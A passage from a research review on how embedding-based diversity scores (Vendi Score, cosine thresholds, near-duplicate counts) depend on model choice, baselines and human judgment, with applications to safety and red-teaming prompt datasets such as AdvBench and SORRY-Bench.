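| Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Graph Entropy | 5,539.1 | 5,538.9 | 5,369.2 | 5,319.6 |

The AI and human essays answer the same questions, so their similar scores for meaning are unsurprising and don't show that language models write about as wide a range of subjects as people do. The difference in style is much clearer. Under the style model, pairs of AI essays have an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (a mean pairwise distance of 0.089), compared with 0.65 for pairs of human essays.

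The embedding model determines which differences count, so a claim that a dataset is diverse is incomplete unless it names the model. Scores from different models also can't be compared. The human essays have a Vendi Score of 89.0 with a model that captures meaning and 3.3 with one that captures style, but this doesn't mean they vary 27 times as much in meaning as in style.

The essays also show why subtracting a dataset's own mean can be a mistake. The high cosines between AI essays probably reflect a shared style. Centring each set on its own mean would remove this style from the data, and much of the result.

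### The same model with another instruction

Many newer embedding models accept an instruction along with the text, such as an instruction to represent the text for clustering or search. Two researchers can therefore get different embeddings from the same model and dataset if they use different instructions.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia under instructions for several kinds of task to measure how much difference the instruction makes. For each instruction, they estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions that the data locally fill. It can be far smaller than the number of dimensions in the embeddings.

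The method estimates intrinsic dimension by comparing each text's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is often noticeably further away than the first when there are few dimensions, but the two distances become nearly equal when there are many. If the data evenly fill D dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is 2 to the power 1/D. This ratio is about 1.07 for an intrinsic dimension of 11 and about 1.02 for 38.

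| Model | Clustering | Classification | Similarity of meaning | Search queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 10.8 | 22.0 | 38.5 | 31.9 |
| E5-mistral | 13.0 | 22.3 | 34.1 | 51.4 |
| SFR-2 | 16.3 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 81.4 |
| Nomic | 26.3 | 27.8 | 32.8 | 34.7 |

gte-Qwen2's embeddings of the same texts fill about 11 dimensions when the model is given instructions for clustering and 38 when it is given instructions for similarity of meaning. The difference is smaller for Nomic, which takes a short prefix instead of a full instruction. Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that sorting texts into categories requires only the details that distinguish the categories, while search and similarity depend on finer differences. Consistent with this, gte-Qwen2 classified texts almost as well with only the first eight numbers of each embedding as with all 3,584.

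They did not compute Vendi Scores, and intrinsic dimension describes local structure rather than the whole spectrum. But a change this large in how the texts are arranged would very likely affect diversity scores too. Ren and colleagues also found that an instruction changes the common component. With an instruction to classify the text, the mean embedding of E5-large-instruct turned by about 30 degrees and its length rose from 0.85 to 0.93. The increase in length raises the average cosine between texts from 0.72 to 0.86, so mean pairwise distance roughly halves even though the texts are the same. An instruction for search had much less effect, turning the mean by 8 degrees.

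The best instruction to give the embedding model depends on what the developer wants to measure. A clustering instruction may suit a developer who wants to know how many topics a dataset has, while a similarity instruction may be better for one who also cares about differences within a topic. In either case, the developer should use the same instruction for every dataset and report its exact wording.

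### Can the cosine itself be arbitrary?

A more basic worry is that cosines between embeddings may not measure similarity at all. This was a problem with older language models. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated how much each dimension contributed in four of these models, including BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, a single dimension out of 768 supplied 99.6% of the average cosine between words.

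The dominant dimensions raised cosines overall and also largely determined which words appeared similar. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from a late layer of BERT, cosines computed from the remaining dimensions explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines. The dominant dimensions were strongly related to punctuation and to a word's position in the text, and they influenced the models' predictions much less than they influenced the cosines. Standardizing each dimension, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, brought the cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity.

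These were vectors for single words, or parts of words, from models not trained to produce meaningful cosines. With modern embedding models, Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only a quarter of the dimensions and lost very little performance, even when they chose the dimensions at random. The useful information therefore can't be confined to a handful of dimensions. The older finding still matters to anyone who takes vectors directly from inside a general language model.

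*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) argues more generally that the cosine between two embeddings can change while a model's predictions stay the same. It studies simple recommendation models, which represent users and items (such as films) as vectors and predict a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors. Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has (2, 1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. If we multiply the first entry of each film's embedding by 3 and divide the first entry of the user's by 3, the predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films is 0.8. Rescaling the second entries in the same way instead would make it −0.8.

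All these versions are equally good under one common training objective, so training with that objective does not determine the cosines. Steck and colleagues show an extreme case in which one of these versions gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. Another common objective penalizes large user and item embeddings separately. This makes the cosines unique, but whether they are the best measure of similarity remains an open question.

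Steck and colleagues expect similar or larger problems in deep neural networks, but they tested only linear models. One remedy they propose is to train on cosines directly, which removes the freedom to rescale dimensions because rescaling would then change the training objective. Ren and colleagues checked the outputs of 29 embedding models and found that 28 produced embeddings of length 1, for which the inner product equals the cosine. The argument is therefore weaker for text embeddings than for recommendation models.

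However, a common way of training on cosines only requires matching texts to have a higher cosine than non-matching ones. Adding the same amount to every cosine wouldn't change these comparisons, so the method doesn't fix the cosine of unrelated texts. This may be one reason that cosine varies so much between models. A model can therefore be excellent at search, where only the order of the results matters, and still give diversity scores that are useless as counts.

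### Long texts

Embedding models accept only a limited amount of text, and software often cuts off the rest. Suppose the conversations in a safety dataset all begin with the same long instructions and end with the user's request. If the limit falls before the request, the conversations will have identical embeddings and a Vendi Score of 1, however varied the requests are.

The emb-diversity software can instead split a long text into chunks and average their embeddings. This avoids the cut-off but can make long texts look alike, because averaging cancels much of what is specific to each chunk and keeps what all the embeddings have in common. For example, if a model gives unrelated texts an average cosine of 0.35 and each document has five unrelated chunks, the average cosine between documents is about 0.73. Chunks of a real document usually share a topic, so the effect would be smaller, but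 a dataset of long conversations could still score lower on diversity than one of short prompts just because its texts are longer.

When Su and colleagues tested emb-diversity on news, abstracts, GitHub and YouTube, they used only lines of 201 to 300 characters so that long texts would not distort the scores. They did not measure how large that distortion would be. EmbDivBench also uses only short sentences, and Tsukagoshi and Sasano did not analyse how their results vary with text length. A developer whose texts vary widely in length could group them by length and compare scores within each group.

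### Intent, negation and language in safety prompts

Ren and colleagues, Tsukagoshi and Sasano, and Su and colleagues show that embedding models can disagree, but they worked with Wikipedia, essays and general benchmarks. None of them computed diversity scores for red-teaming prompts or safety training data, so their results don't show how much models disagree about safety data. Tsukagoshi and Sasano's classification tasks did include toxic online comments, but training a classifier to recognize toxic comments doesn't measure how varied a set of prompts is.

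Intent is one problem that matters much more for safety prompts than for Wikipedia sentences. A homeowner and a burglar might both ask how people get through locked windows, with only a few words showing which one is asking. Some safety tests pair harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic to check that a model refuses only the harmful ones. An embedding model that places texts on the same topic close together would make such a test look repetitive.

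Negation raises a similar problem, since "how to disable an alarm" and "how to stop someone disabling an alarm" share most of their words. Suppose a developer takes a dataset of unrelated requests and adds the opposite of each one. If each request has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its opposite, the Vendi Score rises by only 12%, even though each added request may need a different response from the original.

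Translation can cause the reverse error. If a developer adds a translation of every request, and each translation has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original, the Vendi Score rises by 38% without any new requests. Ren and colleagues found that, for E5-large-instruct, the mean embedding of Wikipedia sentences in ten languages was only 13 degrees from the mean for English alone. A mean from English text may therefore be adequate for centring a multilingual dataset with that model, but the closeness of these averages doesn't show whether the model places a translation close to its original.

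Developers can check these properties before using a score. *SORRY-Bench* is suitable for this because it includes 20 rewritten versions of each of its 440 original requests, for 9,240 prompts in total. Adding 20 exact copies of each request would leave the Vendi Score unchanged, so if the full set scores much higher than the originals, the embedding model is counting differences in wording or language as diversity. That is desirable for some purposes, but not for a claim about how many kinds of request a dataset contains.

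To test whether an embedding model captures intent and negation, a developer could write a few dozen sets of three prompts: a request, a rewording of it, and a request on the same topic with the opposite purpose. With a suitable model, the first prompt should have a higher cosine similarity to the rewording than to the opposite request. If the reverse is often true, a diversity score that uses the model will increase more for new wording than for new intent.

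## What does a score mean without a baseline?

The embedding model largely determines how similar texts appear, so a cosine similarity of 0.8 or a Vendi Score of 5 means little without a baseline. A recent dispute over whether language models all give similar answers shows how much the choice of baseline matters.

### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argued that language models repeat themselves and one another when they answer open-ended questions. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

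Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and chose 100 of them. They had 25 models answer each request 50 times, embedded the answers, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers from the same model to the same request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. As a baseline, they paired answers at random across requests, and the averages for these pairs all fell between 0.1 and 0.2.

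Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. Min-p, a method of picking words designed to make output more varied, helped only a little. With it, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request still had a similarity above 0.8.

The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues' paper is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They worry that people who rely on these models will come to think more alike. They acknowledge that embeddings may miss some creative variation and that the river and weaver description may be too simple.

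### Different ideas can also pass 0.8

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. Answers to different requests had very low similarities, with a median of about 0.11. But such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. People's answers to those two requests would be dissimilar too, so this baseline shows only that models stay on topic.

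A more demanding baseline is the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in two ways. For each of 15 requests, a language model labelled the main idea of each of 100 answers, without using embeddings. For 50 requests, they grouped the embeddings with clustering algorithms and paired answers from different clusters.

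| Pairs of answers | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not reported | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs (original paper, min-p) | not reported | 81% | 61% |

Answers to the same request score above 0.8 in similarity 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as answers with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real. But the excess is much smaller than the original baseline suggested.

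Answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, which raises the cosine similarity between every pair. If this shared component contributes 0.7, two answers score 0.8 even when the similarity between their remaining components is only a third. The shared component therefore lowers diversity scores, just as a direction common to all of a model's embeddings does.

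No single similarity threshold would work for every request. The typical cosine similarity between answers labeled as different ideas was 0.33 for one request and 0.81 for another. Even within a single request, cosine similarity is only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. A random same-idea pair scores higher than a random different-idea pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

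The new baseline has weaknesses too. There is no fixed rule for how finely to divide ideas, and labels that split one idea into two will make "different" ideas look more similar than they are. Also, language models wrote both answers in every pair, so if all models share a way of writing about a topic, the baseline will be higher and will hide some of the homogeneity that Jiang and colleagues were looking for.

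### Comparing models with people

When a language model labelled 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% used the river as a metaphor for time and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers are clearly concentrated on one metaphor, and weaving is too rare to count as a second main group. They could be narrower than people's answers or much like them, because time as a river is one of the oldest human metaphors and nobody knows what share of people would choose it. Human answers to the same requests would help to resolve this, but Jiang and colleagues did not collect any.

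The same problem affects another of the original measurements. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each request, and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model wrote in a distinct way, all 50 would come from one model. Fifty answers picked at random would come from about 22. Eight is between the two, but it is unclear how many of 25 varied writers would appear in such a group.

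Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Studies of other tasks do have human baselines, and they suggest that models really are less varied than people. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave the same creativity tests to 102 people and to models from seven developers. One test asked for unusual uses for objects such as a fork. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, and prose style should have little effect on this result because the tests call for lists in a fixed format. To guard against AI-written answers, they excluded 12 suspicious participants and used answers from earlier in-person studies as a check.

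Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, wrote eight answers of their own to each of 100 prompts. They expected these answers to be less varied than those of people in general, because they all worked or studied at one institution, but the answers were still more varied than those of most of the 20 models they tested. They measured variety by counting distinct answers rather than averaging cosines, and treated two answers as different if someone who had read one would benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with their labels on 79% of the remaining 100.

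The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones may be just as repetitive. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original paper.

### When two scores disagree

Those metaphors covered 12 topics, including time, love and food, and each model gave 50 answers per topic. Time was the least diverse topic by one score and the most diverse by another.

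| Measure | Rank of "time" (1 = least diverse of 12) |
|---|---|
| Mean cosine, within each model | 1 |
| Mean pairwise distance, all models together | 3 |
| Effective number of ideas, from labels | 2 |
| Effective rank, within each model | 11 |
| Participation ratio, within each model | 12 |

Effective rank and participation ratio do not measure how tightly the answers cluster here, because Schaeffer and colleagues centred the embeddings. Most answers about time use the river metaphor, but the small differences between their embeddings point in many directions. A paper that reported only effective rank could have presented time as one of the most varied topics.

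The mean cosine agreed with the idea labels for the topic of time, but not for every topic. Hope was the fourth least diverse topic by mean cosine but the second most diverse by the effective number of ideas.

Changes in a score can be just as hard to interpret. When the researchers told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective rank of all the answers on a topic almost tripled on average, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant, so by that measure diversity may not have changed at all.

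The idea count probably missed something, though, because it included an idea only if at least ten of 100 sampled answers expressed it. About 20 of the 100 answers fitted no such idea with the ordinary prompt, and around 40 with the poet prompt. The remaining 60 or so could yield at most six qualifying ideas, so the count could not have tripled even if the number of ideas had. The other 40 may contain many rare ideas or just unusual wording. The most common idea's share of the answers that fitted an idea also fell from 48% to 34%. The poet prompt therefore probably changed more than the wording, but the jump in effective rank can't be used to tell how much more.

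### What a near-duplicate count measures

Researchers also commonly use cosine thresholds to find near-duplicates in datasets, but they choose very different ones. *GSM-SEM* (2026), a paper on generating variations of maths problems, uses 0.85 and describes it as widely recognized. Other papers have checked thresholds against pairs of texts. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that the practical threshold for programming problems was between 0.5 and 0.6. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) chose 0.89 for statements of scientific hypotheses because it best matched hand-made labels.

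A cosine score is hard to interpret without a baseline, partly because embedding models use different parts of the cosine scale. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. One model gave 17.5% of the pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, and another gave 84.5%. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another.

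The same caution applies to Golchin and Wetter's count of unique prompts. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the 520 prompts in the safety test AdvBench were unique, against nearly 94% of the maths problems. A prompt is unique if its similarity to every other prompt is below the threshold, so one close neighbour disqualifies it, and each AdvBench prompt has 519 potential neighbours. If the pairs that reach the threshold were scattered at random, they would have to make up only about 0.4% of all pairs to leave 11% of the prompts unique. At the same rate, 66% of the prompts in a set of 100 would be unique.

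Near-duplicates usually come in groups, so the real pass rate is probably higher than 0.4%. But the calculation shows how sensitive the count is to errors. A dataset of 520 prompts that never repeats a request would also be counted as only 11% unique if 0.4% of its pairs passed the threshold because of similar wording.

Shared phrasing can easily cause such errors. Suppose every prompt in a dataset starts with the same few words, and this shared opening contributes 0.5 to every cosine, with the remaining content weighted by the other half. Two requests whose remaining content has a similarity of 0.7 would then score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The effect is likely to be strongest for short prompts, because the opening makes up more of the text. Maths word problems usually run to several sentences, with their own characters, objects and numbers, so they are a poor match for one-line requests in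 length and format. The gap between 11% and 94% is good evidence that the safety prompts are more alike, but weaker evidence that they repeat the same requests.

Repetitive phrasing can still be a defect, since a test with only one style of wording can't show how a model handles others. The remedy is to reword the prompts, whereas a dataset that repeats the same requests needs new ones.

Duplicates may also be concentrated in one part of a dataset, which a single percentage doesn't show. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, checked 200 questions from four sources by comparing short sequences of characters instead of embeddings. It found 38 redundant questions, all from the same source. If those 38 add no information, the test has 162 independent questions, and its confidence intervals should be about 11% wider.

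### Building a baseline

A good comparison set has as many texts as the dataset, of similar length and in the same format. For a test of one-sentence harmful requests, the comparison set could be one-sentence harmless requests on a wide range of subjects, with the same opening phrases in the same proportions. If the harmful requests still have more close neighbours, the shared openings can't be the reason.

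Length needs checking even when the texts answer the same question. The prompts that Schaeffer and colleagues tried changed the median answer length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original. The researchers ruled out length as the explanation for the higher scores, partly because the poet prompt produced the largest gains and the shortest answers.

Paraphrases of a single request give a floor for the score. For example, 100 paraphrases with a cosine of 0.85 between every pair have a Vendi Score of 3.0, although they all make the same request. If a dataset of 100 prompts also scores 3 with the same embedding model, the score is no evidence that the dataset contains more than one request. There should be as many paraphrases as prompts in the dataset, because the floor rises with the number of texts.

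Suppose a dataset scores 12. That score is much more informative if the developer also reports two baselines, a score of 3 for paraphrases of one request and a score of 40 for a matched set of unrelated requests.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a safety dataset, can be used to study individual pairs. It contains sets of three prompts about the same task: one harmless, one malicious and one that could be either. Each ambiguous prompt also has four paraphrases. Cosines between the paraphrases show how similar two wordings of one request are, and cosines between the harmless and malicious prompts show how similar two different requests about one task can be. If the two ranges overlap heavily, no threshold will separate repeated requests from different ones.

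To set a threshold for a particular dataset, people need to read some of its pairs. Most random pairs are plainly different, so it is more efficient to sample a fixed number from each band of cosines, such as 0.80 to 0.85. It also helps to hide the cosines from the readers. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) has a useful scale for judging the pairs, from 1 to 5. Readers check whether two prompts have the same intent, difficulty and content, and whether a model should comply with both or refuse both. Near-identical paraphrases get a 5. A prompt that asks how to do something and one that asks why it is illegal get a 2, even though they share a topic.

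The share of true duplicates in each band then shows where to put the threshold. The pairs just above it deserve the most attention, because pairs of different requests usually far outnumber duplicates. A dataset of 520 prompts has about 135,000 pairs, so if 0.1% of them are different requests that score above the threshold, about 135 pairs will be wrongly counted as duplicates.

Tacheny did such a calibration for each of the six embedding models, using 5,749 rated pairs to fit a curve that converts cosines into human ratings. Before calibration, people had also given a rating of at least 0.8 to between 29% and 73% of the pairs that passed a threshold of 0.8, depending on the model. Calibration raised the range to 79% to 86%.

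The curves underestimated people's ratings on two other datasets, probably because the raters had followed different instructions. Developers therefore need to calibrate on their own kind of prompts, using the definition of "the same request" they will use for the count. Calibration also leaves the order of pairs essentially unchanged. If an embedding model places a request closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase, no threshold will count the paraphrase as the same request without also counting the opposite.

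## Do the scores agree with human judgments?

People can usually tell whether two prompts make the same request. Judging how varied a whole set of prompts is is harder, and the answers depend on how researchers ask. If people often disagree with one another, even a perfect diversity score would often differ from their judgments. Correlations with human judgments are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers collected those judgments.

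### Asking people how varied a set is

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) compared several ways of collecting human judgments of diversity. Online workers saw a context, such as the first four sentences of a story, and a set of continuations. Some rated the set's diversity from 1 to 5, and others chose the more diverse of two sets. A third group rated the similarity of every pair of texts in a set, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Rating every pair of texts cost about three times as much as rating whole sets ($1,120 against $360 for 200 sets) and didn't give better results. Another method is to ask people to write sets that are more or less varied, so that the researchers know beforehand which sets are more diverse.

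In trial runs, graduate students gave low diversity ratings to sets of responses that were varied but badly written. In the main study, workers therefore rated the quality of one response first and were then told to ignore quality when judging diversity. The students also found it hard to judge sets of more than ten responses.

People also need to know what kind of diversity to look for. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of image sets. One set might show one kind of object in many materials, and the other many kinds of object in one material. The expected answer depended only on variation in the chosen attribute, here the material. When the question didn't name the attribute, people gave the expected answer for 30% of pairs with four images per set and 27% with eight, no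 better than guessing. Naming it raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. With eight images, asking people to start by counting the different materials raised accuracy further, to 77.9%.

The people who gave "wrong" answers to the vague question may have noticed the variety of objects. The same could happen with safety data. If a researcher asks which of two sets of prompts is more diverse, one reader may think of the harms involved and another of the writing styles.

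A precise question also seems to help people agree. In the main study by Albuquerque and colleagues, which named the attribute and included the counting step, agreement was above 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, asked five people with linguistic training to compare pairs of four-sentence sets using broader criteria. Their agreement was 0.45 on a similar scale. If the two possible answers were about equally common, any two of them agreed on roughly 72% of the pairs.

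### Wording and content

Tevet and Berant ran two tests with these methods, each on story endings, replies to Reddit comments and completions of three-word openings. In the temperature test, they had language models generate sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, then checked how closely each score followed the temperature.

In the content test, human writers each gave five answers to the same context, making them as different as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times. Both sets had varied wording, but only the first had varied content. For example, one writer's first set of answers to "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while the second had five ways of saying "not much". Other workers then rated the sets without knowing which was which.

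The table shows rank correlations with the temperature and with the writers' instructions. Distinct-n is the share of word sequences in a set that are unique. The embedding score is the average cosine similarity with its sign reversed, so it ranks sets exactly as mean pairwise distance does.

| Test and task | Distinct-n | Embedding score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, stories | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
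| Temperature, replies | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Temperature, completions | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Content, stories | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Content, replies | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Content, completions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n tracked temperature better than people did, but it was much worse than they were at detecting differences in content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes a text's form, not its meaning. Their examples also show how temperature affects quality. At a temperature of 0.25, a model finishing a story about a fire next door mostly repeated "It was a fire." At 1.1, its endings included "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was."

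People did best on the content test, with the embedding score not far behind. Because half of the sets belong to each group, a score without ties can't have a correlation above about 0.87, and the human ratings of stories came close to that limit. With the best possible cut-off, human ratings put 95% of story sets, 81% of reply sets and 89% of completion sets in the right group, compared with 90%, 79% and 81% for the embedding score.

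Tevet and Berant also made a harder version of the test by choosing sets for which distinct-n gave no information about content. On samples of 200 sets per task, human ratings were right for 85% to 94% of sets and the embedding score for 79% to 88%, a gap of five or six percentage points on every task. The embedding model dates from 2019, so a newer one might come closer to the human ratings.

These results are better than those of mean pairwise distance on EmbDivBench, the benchmark of Wikipedia sentences, but the sets are much smaller. If five responses change from expressing one idea to five unrelated ones, mean pairwise distance rises from about 0 to about 1, but adding topics to an already varied dataset barely changes it. A score can therefore agree well with people on five texts and still be nearly useless for comparing large, varied datasets.

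The tests also show that people can't fully separate wording from content. Some workers rated only the diversity of form, which the researchers had tried to keep high in both groups. Their ratings still correlated with the difference in content, at 0.35 to 0.56.

### The same ratings in 2026

Researchers still use these data to test new scores. Both papers on PLDiv, the score based on the shortest network linking the texts, reuse the human ratings of about 200 sets of ten responses per task. They compare PLDiv with the Vendi Score, DCScore and MagArea using five embedding models.

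In the first paper, from February 2026, Ba and colleagues reported that PLDiv matched the ratings of replies best under all five models. Under the two largest models, both from the Qwen3 family, it also matched the ratings of stories and completions best. Under the other three, it did about as well as the Vendi Score on those two tasks. In the October paper, PLDiv again did well on replies and completions, but other scores did better on stories.

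Ba and colleagues attribute the exception to the exact duplicates in many story sets, which PLDiv ignores. They also found that the number of distinct responses in a set, which can be counted without embeddings, had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings for stories, 0.68 for completions, and 0.62 for replies. A score could therefore do well on these data largely by detecting exact copies, which many developers remove before measuring a dataset's diversity.

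On the 85 story sets without duplicates, PLDiv had the highest correlation with the human ratings, but only narrowly. DCScore and MagArea had correlations of 0.53 to 0.57, not far behind PLDiv and the Vendi Score. Even a score with a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the ratings. With 85 sets, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.44 to 0.72, far wider than the gaps between the scores' correlations.

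The rated sets also come from the temperature test, so they differ mainly in how randomly a model wrote them. Ratings of the sets from the content test would better show whether a score measures variety of meaning, especially for the harder sets that distinct-n can't separate.

### Shared openings

Zhu and colleagues tested DCScore against human judgment on datasets that Llama 2 models generated at different temperatures. The models did two tasks, completing stories and writing texts to train a classifier, each with and without examples in the instructions. Three people compared whole datasets in pairs, and the researchers ranked the datasets by how often they were judged more diverse.

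| Task | DCScore and people | Temperature and people |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with examples | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Stories, no examples | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Classifier texts, with examples | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Classifier texts, no examples | 0.88 | 0.93 |

DCScore correlates highly with human judgments, but in every case the temperature alone predicted the human ranking better. These correlations also can't be compared with the correlations of about 0.6 for individual story sets, because ranking whole datasets over a wide range of temperatures is easier. Zhu and colleagues did not report how well the Vendi Score or other metrics matched the same three people's judgments, so the experiment doesn't show that DCScore is closer to human judgment than those metrics are.

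The two lowest correlations occurred because more of the texts in those cases began with identical words. People tended to skip the shared opening and judge the rest, while DCScore was affected by the whole text. Safety prompts that share an opening could cause the same disagreement. Developers could check by removing the opening from every prompt and computing the score again.

### Language models as judges

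Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to judge diversity instead. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge sets of four sentences that all had to include the same few words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". When they asked it to choose the more diverse of two sets, it chose the second 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. They therefore had it rate each set separately from 1 to 5, repeated this five times and compared the averages. The instructions included eight example pairs on which human annotators had agreed most.

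With this method, GPT-4o agreed with each of the five trained people on an average of 80.6% of 70 pairs. Any two of those people agreed on roughly 72%, so GPT-4o was about as good a judge as another person would be. But all 70 pairs consisted of well-written sentences.

Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o's ratings to test 12 diversity scores. The test included sets with more and more paraphrases, and sets with nonsensical sentences or shuffled words. The table shows how often five of the scores matched GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse, for sentences written by GPT-4-turbo. Guessing would match half the time. Self-BLEU measures how much the sentences overlap in wording.

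| Score | Well-written sets | Nonsensical or shuffled sets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (sequences of up to three words) | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Chamfer distance | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| Vendi Score, order 0.5 | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| Vendi Score, order 1 | 77.7% | 80.6% |

On well-written text, mean pairwise distance was no better than a count of overlapping words. The Vendi Score of order 0.5 or 1 had the highest overall accuracy for all three models that wrote sentences, but it never beat the best other embedding-based score by more than the margin of error, about two percentage points. The advantage of embeddings also depended on the task. When the texts explained why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense, the best word-based and embedding-based scores both agreed with GPT-4o about 77% of the time.

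These accuracies make the scores look somewhat better than they are. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs that GPT-4o had rated less than half a point apart, which are the hardest to judge. They also never compared a well-written set with a badly written one. The scores could be most wrong in such comparisons, because mean pairwise distance averaged 0.27 for ordinary sentences and 0.42 for nonsensical ones. Adding incoherent machine-written prompts to a dataset could therefore raise its score without adding any usable requests.

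Replacing human judges with a language model can also change how well a diversity score appears to work. Zhu and colleagues repeated their comparison of datasets with GPT-4 as the judge. For stories written with examples, DCScore's correlation was 0.90 with the human ranking and 0.61 with GPT-4's, although the GPT-4 result varied a lot between repetitions. Newer models may be better judges, but they need the same checks for position bias and for agreement with several people.

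### Does any embedding model match people?

Albuquerque and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of embedding models with human judgments of diversity, using images. They collected 24,591 judgments from 20 people, who compared sets of eight images from five image generators. Each comparison specified a concept and an attribute, such as apples and their colour. The researchers then computed Vendi Scores with several embedding models, including ones trained to classify images and ones that combine images with text.

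No embedding model came close to matching human judgments. Excluding ties, the Vendi Score matched people's choice of set about 65% of the time, and the differences between embedding models were not statistically significant. The model that did best on the small collection of sets with known answers lost its advantage on the generators' ordinary output. Giving the combined models the name of the attribute did not help significantly. The embeddings worked well for identifying sets of nearly identical images, but less well when something irrelevant varied, such as the background behind the same animal.

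The Vendi Score agreed with people more often when the difference between the two sets was large. It agreed about 80% of the time when people's counts of the attribute differed by more than four, which happened in about a quarter of the comparisons. It was also more reliable when the researchers combined many comparisons to rank the five generators. With the three kinds of embedding they examined most closely, it never reversed a significant human result, but it found some differences that people had not. For example, it rated DALL-E 3 significantly more diverse than Muse 2.2 under all three.

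A developer choosing between two safety datasets makes only one comparison, so errors can't average out across dozens of concepts. If the embedding model responds to the wrong attribute, adding more prompts won't correct the mistake.

### From ten texts to thousands of prompts

None of these studies had people rate red-teaming prompts or other safety data. The texts were story endings, replies, short completions, everyday sentences and examples for classifiers. Red-teaming prompts can be much longer, and it may take an expert to see that two technical requests are really the same. Agreement on everyday sentences is therefore only weak evidence of agreement on safety data.

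People also judged only four to ten items at a time, and nobody can take in thousands of prompts at a glance. Showing them small random samples would reveal little about large, varied datasets. If a dataset has 50 equally common topics, about 45% of random sets of eight prompts contain a repeated topic. With 500 topics, about 5.5% do, and with 5,000, only about 0.6%. People would have to read roughly 200 of these sets from each dataset to reliably tell 500 topics from 5,000.

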